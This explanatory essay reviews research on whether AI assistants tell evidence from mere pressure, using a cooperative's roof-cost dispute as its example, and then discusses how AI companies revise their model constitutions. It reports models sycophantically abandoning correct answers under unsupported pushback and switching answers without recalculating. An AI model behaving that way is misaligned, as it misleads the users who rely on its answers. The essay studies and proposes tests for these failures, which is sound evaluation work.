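The models answered every question correctly at first. After a reason was withdrawn, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. Many apparently took the loss of a reason to mean that the conclusion no longer held. When they could reason briefly before answering, their accuracy in the cases where the answer should have stayed the same rose to 74.5%. Five of the models also took the test with an instruction to review the remaining evidence. This improved their accuracy in these cases by 8.6 percentage points on this task, but by only 3.2 points on average across four tasks.

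An assistant with this weakness would find the error in the estimate and propose a higher charge, even if the city had already promised the grant. The cooperative could guard against this by having the assistant calculate the charge from current figures, including grants, before it comments on the old one.

### New evidence and mere pressure

Members will sometimes tell the assistant that it is wrong, with or without a reason. In an early test, *Are You Sure?* (2023), researchers challenged models' answers with lines such as the title, and in one version the user claimed to have a doctorate in linguistics. The models became less accurate. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in two small models. Under pressure without evidence, they changed about 42% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers.

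A model that never gave way would pass such a test, but it would be useless to the cooperative because it would also ignore the surveyor. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both how often four small models gave up a right answer when a user merely suggested a wrong one and how often they corrected a wrong answer after reading a note with relevant evidence. The models gave way to pressure 17% to 74% of the time and used the evidence 54% to 64% of the time. All four used the evidence less when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. A member who has the surveyor's letter should therefore attach it rather than paraphrase it.

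Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure, which often made them worse at learning from evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, a Llama model gave way to pressure 33 percentage points less often after the training, but it corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often. Training both skills together reduced this tradeoff but did not remove it. They also found that the two behaviors depend on many of the same components inside the models, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other.

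Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven much stronger commercial models in about 760,000 trials. They ran each conversation with and without one line of pressure, so they could subtract changes that would have happened anyway. On 240 moral questions, the effect depended heavily on the kind of pressure. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when a user fairly confidently stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when a user mildly disputed its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict more often in response to the mild dispute (22 points) than to the opposite view (13 points). A cooperative that tested its assistant with only one kind of complaint could therefore get a misleading result.

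Claude Opus 5's answers hardly changed when a user stated the opposite view or mildly disputed them. This is encouraging, but the users in this experiment offered no evidence, so the result doesn't show whether Opus 5 would change its mind for a good reason.

Arithmetic questions are more informative because they have right answers. When users challenged Claude Sonnet 4.6, it usually recalculated. It showed its work in 15% of replies without pressure and in 70% to 91% with most polite forms of pressure, and the great majority of those calculations ended in the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often switched without recalculating, and when a user stated the opposite view, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting changed answers alone would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's unexamined switches. Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off, so an assistant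 that reasons before it replies may do better than these results suggest.

Huang and Zhang also replaced some of Sonnet's answers with a full step-by-step calculation. When the calculation was correct, pressure made Sonnet abandon the answer only 4 to 6 points more often, compared with 17 to 32 points when it saw just the result. A calculation with a mistake in it also made Sonnet more likely to keep the wrong answer when users disputed it. The evidence for both effects is limited, since the effect on correct answers was no longer clear on new questions. But the cooperative should be careful, because its minutes calculate the cost of the roof as 40 times 50 times 120, and every step of that calculation is correct except the cost.

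It would help to test the assistant's response to evidence and pressure at the same time. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, did this with small models by writing four versions of each scenario, with and without relevant evidence and with and without pressure from someone with an interest in the result. The cooperative could do the same with the roof:

| | Chair says nothing about the charge | Chair urges members to raise it |
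|---|---|---|
| No letter from the surveyor | The assistant should keep the estimate | It should still keep the estimate |
| Letter from the surveyor | It should flag the estimate | It should flag the estimate in the same way |

A good assistant's answer differs between the two rows but not between the two columns. One round of testing isn't enough, because Guo and Cui found that differences between models could change with the answer format or the neutral message used for comparison. Some instructions reduced a model's tendency to follow pressure by pushing it in the opposite direction. The pressure still affects the answer in that case, as when an assistant lowers its estimate because the chair wants a higher one.

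So current models don't reliably distinguish evidence from pressure, although some do much better than others. These experiments apply pressure only once, while a determined member can write every week. The assistant should log each argument the first time somebody makes it and treat repetitions as the same argument. Twenty-six complaints about the pet ban show that many members want a vote, but 26 emails that all repeat one rumor about the roof being cheap are no evidence of what it will cost.

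### Who can reopen an AI constitution

The assistant's behavior also depends on a document that the cooperative didn't write. AI companies publish descriptions of how their models should act. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Both companies have asked members of the public what such a document should contain, which raises the question of who may reopen the results of those consultations.

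In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI model and voted on one another's proposals, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles that won broad support. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants influenced the experimental model, but they took part only once, and Anthropic decided which of their principles to use in its products.

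*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its existing Model Spec. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also published the data, so outsiders can check which disagreements it acted on.

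Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several parts of the company approves the final version. The public can send comments, and OpenAI says many changes have come from public feedback. It also says that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. This helps people notice a reversal but doesn't let them prevent one.

Anthropic's present constitution dates from January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers. The current online text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls the document the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. *Anthropic unveils new constitution for Claude emphasizing understanding over rule following* reports that the company also describes it as a "living document" that will evolve.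 Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Their answers may influence a later version, but the survey was not a vote on the constitution's text.

At both companies, the people consulted can influence a revision but can't require or block one. This is less troubling than it would be in a cooperative, because survey respondents have no settled judgment for the company to overrule, and the company is responsible for what its models do. But a company that cites public input to win trust for its document should be as ready to consult the public when it expects opposition as when it expects support. If it adopted a rule because a survey favored it, it should survey a similar group before dropping the rule, and publish the result either way.

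Some parts of these documents should also be harder to reopen than others. OpenAI describes many of the Model Spec's rules as defaults, its best guesses about what people want when they haven't said. It can revise these whenever it learns more. But the Model Spec also contains commitments, such as never deliberately using hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity. Users can rely on a commitment like that, so OpenAI would owe them a stronger justification for withdrawing it than a better guess about what people want.

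Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the constitution explains the company's intentions and its reasons for them. This should make mistakes easier to find, because a reader who knows the reason for a rule can tell when the reason no longer applies. A mismatch between a document and a model's behavior is harder to interpret. OpenAI treats a mismatch that training accidentally causes as a serious bug, but it may fix the bug by changing either the model or the Model Spec. If it changes the Model Spec, it should explain why the old rule was wrong, since the model's failure to follow the rule isn't evidence that the rule was wrong.

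The cooperative has no vote on OpenAI's rules, but under those rules a user's explicit instructions override the defaults, though not the hard limits on safety. The members can adopt a standing instruction that the assistant should correct its own work freely, flag errors of fact, keep to contracts, and leave every other decision in force until the members vote. They should also repeat their roof test whenever OpenAI updates the model, because an update can change how the assistant treats their old decisions without any decision by the cooperative.
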